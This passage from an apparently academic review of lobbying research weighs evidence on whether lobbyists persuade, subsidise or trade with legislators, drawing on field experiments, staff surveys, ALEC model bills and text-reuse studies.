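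A committee of 51 is a small sample, and the lobbyists may also have lobbied offices outside it. Gause and Lorenz point out that groups also have to choose among committees and agencies, some of which appeal to a particular group more than others. Hall and Miler describe their analysis as exploratory and the dispute as unusually prominent. They also measure the number of arguments made, not changes in policy. Industry had more contacts and the support of both subcommittee chairs and the full committee's leaders, but the stricter limits went ahead anyway.

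### Whether clients pay for expertise or connections

Lobbyists' income is another clue to what they provide. If they mainly supply analysis, it should depend on what they know. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) tested this with former Senate aides who had become lobbyists. When a senator retired or lost an election, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 23 per cent, according to de Figueiredo and Richter. The senator's departure did not change what the lobbyists knew about policy, so clients had apparently been paying for the connection.

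Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found evidence on both sides. Lobbyists tended to follow the politicians they were connected to, even when those politicians moved to committees that dealt with quite different issues. A health policy specialist, for example, has little analysis to offer a member who now works on defence. But lobbyists who specialised in an issue were more likely than others to have access to politicians of the opposite party, presumably because those politicians valued their expertise.

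These findings do not clearly distinguish between the theories. A former aide's help is more useful to a senator because he knows how her office works, what she wants and which colleagues she trusts. He loses that advantage when she leaves, just as he would if he had been selling introductions. The specialists' access across party lines looks more like persuasion, but party is only a rough guide to who agrees on a particular issue. The revenue result also concerns only former aides, who made up 11 per cent of the lobbyists in the sample that Bombardini and Trebbi describe.

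Another problem with hiring patterns is that they depend on who is available as well as on what a group wants. If most experienced lobbyists are also well connected, a group that wants only expertise will end up paying for connections too. *Partisanship, Expertise, or Connections?* (Miller, McCrain and colleagues, 2024) uses its own conjoint experiment to try to avoid this problem.

### A test that doesn't depend on legislators' views

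Foster (2021) argues in *Testing theories of lobbying* that finding out whether lobbyists target allies can't settle the dispute. A legislator may agree with a group because it has lobbied her for decades. Hall and Miler's ratings rule out the 1997 campaign as the source of agreement, but they don't rule out what industry and environmental groups had done before it.

Foster also objects that a group may be buying an ally's time, as Hall and Wayman argued, which looks the same from outside as helping a friend. This problem would remain even if researchers could observe legislators' true opinions. Stephen Bronars and John Lott found that contributions made no difference to how politicians voted in the term before they retired, which suggested that donors had backed people who already agreed with them. Foster replies that retirement isn't a clean test, because a retiring politician may still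 hope for a well-paid lobbying job.

He therefore tests the theories on firms, whose interests are easier to observe. Imagine a policy that cuts costs in one industry and raises them in another. A good version cuts the first industry's costs by 3 points per unit of capital and raises the second's by 1. A bad version cuts the first's by 1 and raises the second's by 3. The firm knows which version is on the table and the politician doesn't. The table compares three firms with 20 units of capital each:

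| Capital in the two industries | Profit from the good version | Profit from the bad version | Can the politician believe the firm? | Relative payment if lobbying is a trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | +60 | +20 | No | 400 |
| 15 and 5 | +40 | 0 | Just | 100 |
| 10 and 10 | +20 | −20 | Yes | 0 |

A firm that operates only in the first industry wants the policy either way, so its recommendation gives the politician no information and it has no reason to pay for a lobbyist. A firm with equal stakes in both wants only the good version, so the politician can trust it. If lobbying works by providing information, the diversified firm should lobby more.

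The prediction reverses in Foster's second model, which treats lobbying as a trade. The politician can shift costs from one industry to the other in return for payment, and the firm's expected payment rises with the square of the difference between its stakes in the two industries. The diversified firm pays nothing because it loses in one industry what it gains in the other.

Foster tested these predictions on North American firms from 1999 to 2020, with 109,658 yearly observations. He measured how far each firm's sales were spread across industries that tend to lobby on the same issues. A company that sells both oil and renewable energy would count as politically diversified, while one that makes cars and musical instruments probably would not. Politically diversified firms spent more on lobbying and were more likely to lobby at all, and the result held when he compared each firm with itself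 over time. (The draft's abstract states the opposite, but its estimates and conclusion agree that these firms lobby more.)

The result favours information over trade, but it depends on the assumption that a firm's related businesses want conflicting things. Two industries may lobby on the same issue because they want the same tax cut. A firm in both industries would then have more reason to lobby, whether by informing politicians or by paying them.

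Foster also counts his finding as evidence against subsidy theory. In a subsidy model, the legislator has no reason to doubt the lobbyist's information, so being believable shouldn't make a firm lobby more. This is a fair objection to the basic model, where lobbyist and legislator share an aim. It is weaker when their aims only partly overlap, as they did for the health group and the committee chair with a steelworks in her district, because an ally then also has to decide what to believe. The test measures what firms spend rather than what their lobbyists do for legislators, and it leaves out citizen groups, where subsidy theory has its clearest advantage.

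### Spending when the government is hostile

State disclosure records allow a similar test on a larger scale. De Figueiredo and Cameron (2019), in *Endogenous Cost Lobbying*, start from another model in which the cost of lobbying makes a claim believable. The legislature wants policy to match some fact about the world, θ (theta), that only the group knows. The group wants policy to be higher than that by an amount δ (delta), so larger claims have to cost it more. In equilibrium it spends

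2δ(θ − θ_min)

where θ_min is the lowest possible value of θ. If θ is 6 and could have been as low as 0, a group with a δ of 1 has to spend 12, and a group with a δ of 2 has to spend 24. The further a group's aims are from the legislature's, the more it must spend.

To test this, de Figueiredo and Cameron followed 600 firms and unions that lobbied in more than one of twelve states. They assumed that firms are closer to Republicans and unions to Democrats. When a state's government went from complete control by a group's allies to complete control by its opponents, the group spent about 30 per cent more on lobbying. When they analysed changes from year to year instead, the estimated increase was 73 per cent.

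Those figures don't show whom the groups contacted, and de Figueiredo and Cameron take no position on that. A union facing a Republican government might spend more trying to persuade Republicans or helping the remaining Democrats obstruct them. It might also spend more because it has more to lose.

State budget rules show that groups spend more on lobbying when more is at stake, which all three theories would predict. Some states write a budget every two years and can hardly change it in between, so a decision there lasts twice as long as under an annual budget. De Figueiredo and Cameron's model predicts that groups in those states will spend twice as much in budget years, and they estimate 82 per cent more, which is statistically indistinguishable from double. They regard this as strong support for their model, and note that campaign contributions follow elections rather than budgets. But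 a favour that lasts two years is also worth about twice as much to a group that buys it, and an ally's work on a two-year budget is worth more to a group that helps her.

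## Whether expert information from lobbyists changes what legislators do

Field experiments avoid the selection problem in Hall and Miler's study because researchers randomly choose which legislators receive the lobbyist's information. Researchers have run several in American state legislatures, where they found lobbyists and staff willing to take part.

### A briefing from the legislature's own staff

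In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (2018), Zelizer tested whether expert information has any effect when no lobbyist is involved. A staff member of the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, met members of a Southern state legislature one at a time and gave them nonpartisan, technical research on pending bills. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that the meetings reached about 75 legislators. The briefings covered 16 bills, and he randomly assigned four to each legislator so he could compare support for the same bill with and without a briefing.

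The briefings made legislators 60 per cent more likely to cosponsor a bill, an increase of about five percentage points. One briefing pointed out a drafting flaw in its bill and persuaded legislators against it. Those who heard about the flaw were less likely to cosponsor the bill and less likely to vote for it.

The gains on the other bills are harder to classify as persuasion or subsidy. Briefings worked best when the briefer and the legislator were similar, and they increased support among legislators who were already inclined to back a bill but not among those who were unlikely to. A legislator who likes the idea of a bill but hasn't had time to read it may sign after a briefing. The briefing has changed her beliefs about the bill, as persuasion theory requires, but it has also saved her work, as in subsidy theory.

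### The same briefing from a lobbyist

For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran a similar experiment in the same legislature in 2016 and added a lobbyist. He was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who attended caucus meetings and interviewed legislators on his public access television show. He was not a highly paid professional, but he had strong relationships in the legislature. The researchers randomly assigned 24 of the 81 participating members to the lobbyist, 29 to the caucus's staff member and the rest to neither. Both briefers had the same information on 16 veterans' bills, and they briefed each legislator assigned to them on four of those bills, chosen at random.

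Legislators had reasons not to support the bills. One would have cut income tax for disabled veterans at a cost to the state, and business groups opposed another that encouraged paid leave on Veterans Day. The lobbyist met 22 of his 24 legislators, and the staff member met 25 of 29.

Legislators cosponsored 16.3 per cent of the bills on which they had no briefing, 13.5 per cent of those on which the lobbyist briefed them and 26.7 per cent of those on which the staff member did. Much of the staff member's apparent advantage was due to chance, because two popular bills came up more often in those briefings. After Camp and colleagues allowed for differences between bills, the staff member's briefings raised support by 4.0 percentage points and the lobbyist's lowered it by 1.2 points.

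They conclude that legislators respond to policy information but are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than this conclusion suggests. With the margin of error, the estimated effect of the staff member ranges from about minus 2 points to plus 10, so the true effect could be zero. The gap of about five points between the two briefers could also be due to chance. Zelizer had found an effect of similar size the year before, with the same staff member giving the briefings, which is a better reason to think the staff member had an effect. But with only one staff member and one lobbyist, the study can't show whether legislators were responding to the briefer's job or to the individual.

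The finding about the lobbyist is firmer because the margin of error for his estimated effect runs from about minus 5 points to plus 3, which excludes an effect as large as the one Zelizer found.

### Research reports by email

The other three experiments took place in a Northeastern state with a well-paid, year-round legislature. In 2016 a private college's in-house lobbyist emailed nearly every legislator to ask for tweets supporting two budget items, student aid for graduates and capital grants for private colleges. Each legislator also received a one-page research report on one of the two items, chosen at random. The report on capital grants explained how colleges could use the money, pointed out that the state had funded only half of the previous year's applications, and claimed that the grants had helped create 10,000 jobs. The lobbyist repeated the experiment in 2017 and also sent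 the report by post.

In 2018 the president of a trade association for colleges emailed forecasts of colleges' economic benefits to about half the legislators and asked them to tweet in support of student aid. The president did not email the other half.

| Experiment | Support without the information | Support with it | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, briefings, 2016 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 |
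| College lobbyist, report, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 |
| College lobbyist, report, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 |
| Trade association president, email, 2018 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

None of these effects is distinguishable from zero. In the college lobbyist's experiments, every legislator received the request for a tweet, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding the report, not the effect of lobbying as a whole. Tweets were also rare. In 2016 there were about three endorsements with the report and six without it, and in 2017 about five and seven. A 60 per cent increase, like the one Zelizer found, would have been only about two percentage points in 2017, which is within the margin of error.

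At least some offices read the emails. One legislator replied, "I am on board and talking to our Higher Ed Chair." Subsidy theory is about efforts like talking to a committee chair, which a count of tweets doesn't capture.

### Phone calls, meals and polls

Yan's *Do Interest Groups or Constituents Influence Roll-Call Votes?* (2020) tested the effect of phone calls on state legislators. As Camp and colleagues summarise it, calls from an interest group's staff made legislators no more likely to support the group's legislation, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents persuaded them.

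*Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) found that lobbying won more support in a restaurant than in legislators' offices. A lobbying firm randomly divided California's legislators into three groups. It asked to meet one group in their Capitol offices and another in a local restaurant, and it did not lobby the third. The lobbyist made the same request in both settings, asking the legislator or an aide to support a state policy and post that support on social media. The researchers' Good Authority article, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, reports that legislators in the restaurant group supported the policy over 25 percentage points more often than those in either other group. Camp and colleagues put the effect of lobbying in this experiment at 12 points, which is roughly the average effect across the office and restaurant groups if the office meetings had no effect.

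The result for the office meetings is consistent with the other null results. The restaurant meetings show that lobbying can change what legislators do in public, but expertise is an unlikely reason, since the request was the same in both places. Grose and colleagues suggest that the setting matters because people are in a better mood and are interrupted less outside the office. An exchange theorist might add that legislators could have been returning a favor if the lobbyist paid for the meal.

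Legislators whose earlier positions were close to the interest group's were more likely to respond to the restaurant meetings than those who were ideologically distant. The lobbyist therefore seems mainly to have got sympathetic legislators to speak up, rather than to have changed minds. This resembles the effort that subsidy theory predicts from allies, except that the lobbyist asked for a favour and did none of the legislators' work.

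Information about voters may influence legislators more than information about policy. Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents. This supports Hansen's argument that legislators listen to groups that know what voters want, but it doesn't show that legislators would believe the same poll from a lobbyist. Camp and colleagues deliberately tested policy expertise rather than information about voters.

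### How congressional staff treat friendly and unfriendly sources

Researchers have tested the effect of information in Congress mainly by giving staff hypothetical cases. In *More than Mere Access*, Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2023) asked 436 congressional staffers to imagine that someone had requested a meeting to ask the office to propose a bill or to stop one. The survey randomly varied the request and the visitor, who was a constituent, a donor to the member's campaign, or a lobbyist for either a national consumer group or a large business. It also randomly varied whether the visitor offered a poll of the district or evidence about local jobs, and whether that information came from the visitor's own analysis, a centre-left think tank or a centre-right one.

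Staff said they were no more likely to meet donors or lobbyists than constituents. *Outsourced Congress* (Furnas 2020), the dissertation that reports the experiment in full, converts their answers to a scale from 0 to 100. Staff rated themselves 7 points less likely to meet a donor than a constituent, 3 points less likely to meet a business lobbyist and 8 points less likely to meet a consumer lobbyist, all within the margin of error. They also rated themselves 11 points less likely to use a donor's information than a constituent's. Kalla and Broockman's field experiment is better evidence on access, because staff may not want to tell researchers that money matters. It found that senior officials were more willing to meet visitors described as donors.

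The politics of the think tank made more difference. The table gives its effect in points on the same scale, compared with offering a poll of the district:

| | Democratic offices: centre-left think tank | Democratic offices: centre-right think tank | Republican offices: centre-right think tank | Republican offices: centre-left think tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the meeting | −2.3 | −7.0 | +1.7 | −2.1 |
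| Use the information | +7.5 | −5.8 | +8.3 | −3.8 |
| Recommend the visitor's position | +2.5 | −12.1 | +5.9 | −10.7 |
| See the visitor as representative of the district or state | +6.9 | −2.5 | +11.9 | −11.4 |

The clearest effect on recommendations is the penalty for citing the other side's think tank. The benefit of citing a friendly one is smaller and could be zero in both parties. A lobbyist who brings a report from the other side's think tank may therefore do worse than one who brings only a poll.

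Staff were also much more willing to meet a visitor than to support the visitor's position. About 70 per cent were at least somewhat likely to take the meeting. Half of those would probably use the information, and fewer than a third of that half would recommend the visitor's position, or about one staffer in ten overall. Staff were more willing to recommend stopping a bill than proposing one. Furnas points out that introducing a bill takes time and resources, while a member can obstruct one by telling a party leader that she opposes it. This difference fits subsidy theory's assumption that effort is scarce.

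In a 2019 experiment in the same dissertation, staff chose between two short policy papers on drug prices and then between two on the minimum wage. The experiment varied the think tank's name and the paper's conclusion independently. A conclusion that suited the staffer's party raised the chance of choosing a paper by about 22 percentage points, and a think tank from the staffer's side raised it by about 24. Staff therefore use the name as a shortcut but also consider what the paper recommends. Republican staff also gave favourable ratings to papers from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a liberal think tank known for rigorous work, so a think tank's reputation may sometimes influence staff from the other party.

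In Furnas's survey results, staffers' own ideology explained about 23 per cent of the variation in how far they trusted left-of-centre and right-of-centre think tanks, while their bosses' ideology explained less than 3 per cent. This complicates Hall and Deardorff's treatment of a legislator and her staff as one enterprise with one set of priorities. If an aide decides which reports to read, a lobbying group may need to share the aide's aims as well as the legislator's. Only about 5 per cent of the staff whom the researchers approached answered either survey, so these figures may not describe Congress as a whole.

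### What the 45 per cent estimate measures

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, asked senior congressional staff the more sensitive question of whether they had developed a new perspective on a policy after speaking with a group that had contributed to their member's campaign. Since staff might not admit this, the survey used a list experiment. Half the staff saw a list of four items, and half saw the same list with an item about campaign contributors added. Staff reported only how many items they agreed with, so the researchers could compare the two groups' averages without knowing who had agreed with the sensitive item.

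Staff who saw the shorter list agreed with 2.84 items on average, and those who saw the longer list agreed with 3.30. The difference, 0.454 before rounding, implies that about 45 per cent of the staff had developed a new perspective after speaking with a contributor.

This doesn't show that 45 per cent changed their minds because of a contribution, or that they changed their advice to the member. A new perspective could be a better argument for a position the staffer already held, and Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues accept that some staff may learn from contributors because they share broad aims. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a standard error of 27 percentage points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 98 per cent. It is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only in a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that the effect can't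 be negative.

Another experiment in the same study suggests that letters can affect how staff see voters' opinions. Staff imagined receiving letters about a bill from either employees of a large local company, ordinary constituents or members of a nonprofit citizens' group. The employees' letters seemed at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions to 62 per cent of the staff who imagined them, compared with 34 per cent for constituents' letters and 29 per cent for the nonprofit's. The groups were small, with 17 to 36 people in each, but the difference is probably not due to chance. It is less clear whether employees' letters affected what staff said they would tell the member. A company that organises a letter-writing campaign may therefore persuade an office that the district agrees with it, even if the letters change nobody's view of the policy.

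### What the null results mean

The field experiments count against the idea that lobbyists can win over legislators in general by supplying expert information. The strongest evidence comes from the veterans' advocate, whose briefings had no detectable effect even though he knew the subject and many of the legislators, met nearly everyone on his list in person and faced no competing lobbyists.

The emails are weaker evidence against persuasion theory. In signalling models, legislators ignore claims that take no effort to make and are hard to check, and emailing 200 offices takes almost no effort. A report might also attract some legislators and put others off, leaving the average unchanged. Legislators also get so many requests from lobbyists, colleagues and party leaders that they have to ignore most of them. Camp and colleagues suggest that their experiments may simply have recorded some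 of these ordinary refusals.

The results provide little evidence about subsidy theory, because the experiments measured public positions and not effort. Cosponsoring a bill or posting a tweet takes very little effort. The lobbyists also supplied information about proposals that were already largely settled, with less drafting left to do. Camp and colleagues cite Hall and Deardorff for the possibility that lobbyists' help matters more earlier in the process.

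The experiments also mixed allies with opponents and uncommitted legislators, whom subsidy theory doesn't expect to respond, and this could hide an effect on allies. Suppose a quarter of the legislators are allies, and the information makes each of them eight percentage points more likely to act but has no effect on anyone else. The average effect would be two points, and the results for the advocate's briefings and the 2017 reports don't rule out an effect of that size. The email experiments also left out some of the legislators who could get the most done. In 2016 the college's lobbyist kept a few party leaders out of the random draw to be sure of contacting them, and the 2018 experiment excluded chamber leaders and holders of key committee posts.

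The 2018 email gave its 96 recipients economic forecasts and a hashtag, which an ally could have used, but none of them tweeted. A critic could fairly cite this against a crude version of subsidy theory in which any material given to an ally produces activity. But a tweet takes a minute to write, so the email saved an office very little work.

The null results don't confirm subsidy theory either. The theory predicts that information won't convert opponents, but so does the simpler explanation that busy legislators ignore their email.

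### An experiment that would test subsidy theory

A direct test of the subsidy theory would give practical help to allied legislators and measure how much work they do. Some evidence on staffing comes from research by Devin Judge-Lord and others, which the University of Michigan's Ford School described in 2026. It found that additional capacity, especially staff, supports more work on behalf of constituents. The researchers think larger committee staffs probably explain much of what they found for chairs. But chairs gain control of the agenda when they gain staff, so an experiment would need to vary the help alone.

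Researchers would begin by recording each legislator's position before the lobbyist made contact, as Hall and Miler did with the environmental coalition's ratings. They would work with a group that had more willing allies than its lobbyists had time to help, and randomly choose which of them to help. The experiment should start months before any vote, while the text was still being written.

One set of allies would receive the group's ordinary public material. Another would also receive a simple grant, such as a finished speech. A third would receive a matching grant, in which the lobbyist worked on an amendment only for as long as the legislator's aide did. The researchers would count amendments, hearing questions, letters to agencies and approaches to colleagues, and ask aides to record their hours. They would need both measures because a simple grant can raise an office's output while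 its aides work fewer hours.

Zelizer assigned help to particular bills within an office, but researchers should assign it to whole offices. Help with one bill may draw an aide away from others, and if those other bills serve as the comparison, the experiment will overstate the help's effect. Assigning whole offices would also let researchers measure how much work on other issues the legislator gave up.

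Subsidy theory predicts that the allies who received help would do more on the issue without changing their positions. To test persuasion theory as well, the lobbyist would offer the same material to a random half of the uncommitted legislators. If those legislators moved towards the group's position while the allies' workload stayed the same, the results would favour persuasion theory. The group's PAC would need to treat every office alike, so that contributions couldn't explain the difference.

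The main practical difficulty is sample size. Suppose a legislature has 60 allies, half of them receive help, and the rest average four actions each on the issue, with a standard deviation of four. The experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if help added about three actions per ally, an increase of more than 70 per cent. With 240 allies across several legislatures, it would have the same chance of detecting an increase of about one and a half actions. The researchers would also need lobbyists who were willing to let chance decide whether some of their most useful allies received help, and the college's lobbyist was unwilling to do this.

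## Whether groups that draft bills help or distort representation

The lobbyists in those experiments mostly supplied information about proposals that someone had already written. Interest groups also write proposals, and drafting is the easiest kind of subsidy to study because it leaves a written text. A model bill is text that an outside group writes for legislators to introduce. It saves a legislator's office most of the work of writing a bill, and the group can offer the same text in all fifty states.

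### How a model bill travels

Conservative activists founded the best-known source of model bills, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), in 1973. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) reports that its members include about 2,000 state legislators, roughly a third of the total, and several hundred companies. Legislators pay $50 a year, and companies pay between $7,000 and $25,000.

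ALEC's members meet in task forces, each of which drafts bills on one subject. If ALEC's board approves a bill, ALEC circulates it and legislators introduce it in their home states. ALEC's policy director has acknowledged that outside sources, including companies and attorneys, do most of the drafting. ALEC also answers legislators' research questions and offers its members and staff as expert witnesses.

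ALEC makes no campaign contributions, so it is a better case for studying subsidies than most business groups are. The case is still imperfect because corporate members often pay for legislators to travel to its conferences, where the entertainment has included baseball games and cigar parties.

One ALEC model bill requires people with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, to seek money from a compensation trust before they can sue a company. Legislators introduced it in at least 32 states, and it became law in 12. In Colorado, its sponsor, Senator Jerry Sonnenberg, relied on people he called "my experts" to explain it at a 2017 hearing. One of them was co-chairman of ALEC's civil justice task force and a paid consultant to an arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby. Sonnenberg later said he hadn't known about the Chamber connection. Colorado's legislature rejected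 the bill that year and again in 2018.

### How researchers find copied text

The Colorado case comes from a 2019 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, USA TODAY and *The Arizona Republic*. Reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills and used a computer program to compare them with nearly a million bills, most from 2010 to 2018. The program reduced each word to its root, so that "walked" would match "walking", and then looked for pairs that shared a keyword, such as "guns", and a run of at least six words. It scored each pair out of 100, based on the length of the longest shared passage and the number of shorter ones.

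At least 10,000 bills scored 80 or more, and over 2,100 of those became law. In its account of the method, the Center for Public Integrity estimates that legislators probably copied another 10,000 bills that scored lower.

One of the reporters called this the first concrete measure of how much legislation special interests write. Farrell (2019) disputed that in *The Lavatories of Democracy*. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, by Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, had already traced 10,370 bills and 1,573 laws from between 1995 and 2013 to nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from one business group. Their method also found bills that used the same concepts in different words, which the newspapers' program would have missed.

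Political scientists also use a simpler measure called cosine similarity, which compares how often each word appears in two texts. If *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the number of times word *i* appears in each, the score is

Σ*A*ᵢ*B*ᵢ / (√Σ*A*ᵢ² × √Σ*B*ᵢ²)

It equals 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no words in common. It ignores word order, so "the state shall not fine the owner" and "the owner shall not fine the state" score 1.

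No program can find a model bill that its authors kept private. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on "Copycat Legislation," from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* points out that identical language doesn't prove that one bill came from another, and gives the example of seat belt laws, which are nearly identical in many states.

### Which legislators use model bills

If model bills are a subsidy, legislators who agree with the group and have little help of their own should use them most. Hertel-Fernandez tested this with a leaked 1995 ALEC scorecard, which listed 231 laws based on the group's model bills, and a survey in which legislators reported how they spent their time. His estimates imply that a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy, relative to campaigning and constituent work, would enact about 14 ALEC bills in a year, compared with about two in a state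 whose legislators spent the most.

He also examined 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. Those with no committee leadership posts, and so with less access to staff, drew a predicted 17 per cent of the bills they sponsored from ALEC, compared with 7 per cent for those with three or more posts. Conservatives used far more ALEC bills than liberals, even after he controlled for party.

Hertel-Fernandez argues that a shortage of resources matters most among conservatives. For the most conservative legislators, the predicted share falls from 35 per cent with no leadership posts to 10 per cent with three or more, while the most liberal show no clear difference. Much of this contrast follows from the form of his statistical model, which produces larger differences among legislators who already use more ALEC bills. His estimate of any additional effect among conservatives was statistically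 indistinguishable from zero. The contrast still fits subsidy theory, since liberals have little use for ALEC's bills however few staff they have.

Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that these are correlations. A committee chair differs from a newcomer in more than staff, and may have her own committee's bills to sponsor. But legislators' explanations support him. Gene Whisnant, a part-time legislator in Oregon, called ALEC a great resource. His staff was his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week when the legislature was out of session.

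Some legislators who used ALEC bills were not the group's allies. About 36 per cent of the non-Republicans in the ten states introduced or sponsored at least one. Patrick Hope, who co-chaired Virginia's Progressive Caucus, said some of its members introduced such bills because they seemed good for business and nobody had explained how they might affect workers. Subsidy theory assumes that legislators can tell which groups share their aims, but these legislators apparently couldn't.

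### Speeches from Genentech

Members of Congress have far more staff than most state legislators, but they also use text written by lobbyists. Forty-two House members used talking points from the biotechnology company Genentech, which wanted to show that both parties supported certain provisions of the 2009 health care bill. Pear (2009), in *In House, Many Spoke With One Voice*, obtained emails showing that Genentech's lobbyists had written one statement for Democrats and another for Republicans. The Democratic version praised the bill for creating jobs. The Republican version let members oppose the bill while praising its rules for generic versions of biotechnology drugs. Brand-name companies favoured those rules.

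More than a dozen members submitted statements that lobbyists had written in whole or in part. Representative Robert Brady's chief of staff said he had asked the lobbyist for a draft and "tweaked a couple of words". A spokesman for Phil Hare said that Roche, Genentech's parent company, had drafted part of Hare's statement but that Hare agreed with it. Bill Pascrell said he hadn't known where his staff got his statement.

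Genentech and Roche paid lobbyists nearly $15 million in 2008 and 2009, according to CBS News' *What Genentech and Roche Got From Congress for $15M*, although that sum also covered lobbying on other legislation. The statements were not meant to change the bill, which was hardly open to amendment by then. They show how easily an office will accept finished text but are poor evidence of influence on policy.

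### Whether the legislator would have acted anyway

Researchers can't tell from a copied passage whether the legislator would have sought the same law without help. Melissa Melendez, a Republican in California's legislature, told USA TODAY that she had started with a specific goal and then looked for a model bill to fit it. The group that wrote the bill saved her the work of drafting one, which fits subsidy theory.

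Joe Haveman, a Michigan senator, sponsored a bill to shield the company Crown Cork & Seal from asbestos claims after a lobbyist approached him. He agreed with the draft, but said, "It really had nothing to do with my passion for anything." Without the lobbyist, he would probably have worked on something else. A text-matching program could give Haveman's and Melendez's bills the same score, even though outside help changed what Haveman worked on and may have changed only how quickly Melendez finished.

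### What help for one cause does to the others

Hall and Deardorff begin with the case for this help. Members of Congress don't have time to represent all their constituents vigorously on every issue, so some constituents lose out. Lobbyists add to the resources for that work, and groups without much money can contribute too. Some model bills have made it easier for members of the military to vote or increased the penalties for human trafficking, so not all of them serve an industry.

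Most of the help legislators get with drafting bills comes from groups that can pay for professional lobbyists. Hall and Deardorff argue that democracy requires citizens to be equal in public life, even though a market economy makes them unequal in private life. When an aide drops other work to help a lobbyist, the people who cared about the lowest item on the aide's list lose out. Neither the aide nor the legislator knows what that item was, or whether they would ever have reached it.

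Hall and Deardorff conclude that "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." A legislator who accepts help with a cause her constituents already support feels grateful rather than pressured, and does not face the ethical test she would fail by changing her position for a PAC cheque. Hall and Deardorff suggest that this may be why voters and legislators view corruption in Congress so differently.

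Whether other constituents lose depends on whether the lobbyist's help works as a simple grant or a matching grant. Suppose a legislator divides 100 hours equally between clean air and everything else, and a lobbyist contributes ten hours of work on clean air. With the model from earlier, where σ measures how readily she moves work to an issue that has become easier to advance, progress on each side would be:

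| Form of the lobbyist's help | Clean air | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Simple grant | 55 | 55 |
| Matching grant, σ = 2 | 64 | 46 |
| Matching grant, σ = 0.5 | 58 | 52 |

With a simple grant, the legislator shares the benefit equally among constituents, so the lobbyist's client in effect pays for work on behalf of other people. With a matching grant and a high σ, other constituents get less than they would have without the lobbyist. With a low σ, they gain a little, but the gain for clean air is larger, and Hall and Deardorff consider even that a breach of equality. Serlin and You's mixed results don't settle which of these cases is closest to how a real legislative office works.

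Simple grants can also create inequality across a legislature. Suppose one member spends 80 of her 100 hours on clean air and 20 on housing, and another does the reverse. Only the clean air group can afford a lobbyist, and he gives the first member ten hours of help. If she splits those hours in the same proportion as her own, total progress rises from 100 to 108 on clean air and from 100 to 102 on housing. Neither member's priorities have changed, but the lobbyist has chosen which member gets more done.

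### Honest information about the wrong issue

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argues more broadly in *Republic, Lost* (2011) that Congress should depend on the people alone but has come to depend on those who fund campaigns. He calls this corruption of the institution, even if its members are honest. In his account, lobbyists are at the centre of an economy of gifts and favours that links funders with legislators.

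Lessig agrees with Hall and Deardorff that an institution can fail its citizens without individual wrongdoing, but he gives campaign money a much larger role. One of his remedies is public money for voters to direct to candidates. That could make legislators less dependent on large donors, but it wouldn't give understaffed legislators anyone to check ALEC's bills, or give ALEC's opponents money to write their own bills.

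*Informational lobbying and agenda distortion* (Cotton and Dellis, 2015) cites Lessig's book for an example of interest groups distorting the agenda. Its own model shows that groups can do this without making contributions, lying or hiding evidence. The distortion requires only that a policymaker has limited time and can investigate issues herself, and that investigating them takes effort.

Suppose a legislator has time to pass only one of two reforms, and each has an even chance of being good. The more important reform is worth 100 points to her voters if it is good and -100 if it is bad. The less important one is worth 70 if it is good and -70 if it is bad. Finding out whether a reform is good takes effort that she values at 20 points.

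Without lobbying, she investigates the important reform first. She passes it if it is good and investigates the other reform if it is not. Her voters gain 67.5 points on average.

Now suppose the group behind the less important reform gives the legislator an honest study of it. If the study is favourable, she can pass that reform at once and gain her voters 70 points. Investigating the important reform first would raise the expected gain to 85, but she won't spend 20 points of effort to gain them another 15. If the study is unfavourable, she investigates the important reform as before. Her voters' average gain falls to 60 points, even though the study was honest.

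The backers of the important reform could prevent this loss by giving the policymaker a study of their own, so the harm arises only if they can't afford one or don't think it worth the cost. Cotton and Dellis also find that lobbying can improve policy when it helps a policymaker learn about more issues. But it can do harm even when she already leans towards the group's position, so lobbyists' help isn't harmless just because it goes mostly to allies.

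Cotton and Dellis cite research by Baumgartner and others showing that the most active interest groups don't work on the issues the public considers most important. This finding is consistent with their model, but it doesn't show that legislators would have worked on the public's priorities if the groups hadn't lobbied.

### Whether more staff would reduce the reliance

If legislators use lobbyists' drafts because they lack staff, giving them more staff should reduce the practice. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) compared the text of nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that had spread from state to state, matching each new law to the most similar earlier law from another state. More professional legislatures, meaning those with longer sessions, more staff and higher pay, copied less. They estimated that California, which had the most professional legislature, scored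 about 21 points lower on a 100-point similarity scale than New Hampshire, which had the least professional.

Staff seemed the most likely reason. An extra $100,000 of staff spending per legislator was associated with a similarity score about four points lower, even after accounting for pay and session length. But that estimate was not statistically significant in a second model, which was used because the data violated an assumption of the first.

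Copying another state's law differs from relying on a lobbyist, although the two can overlap. In a 2015 article for LSE, Jansa and Garrett reported that on two issues, legislators had tended to base their bills on interest groups' models rather than on other states' laws.

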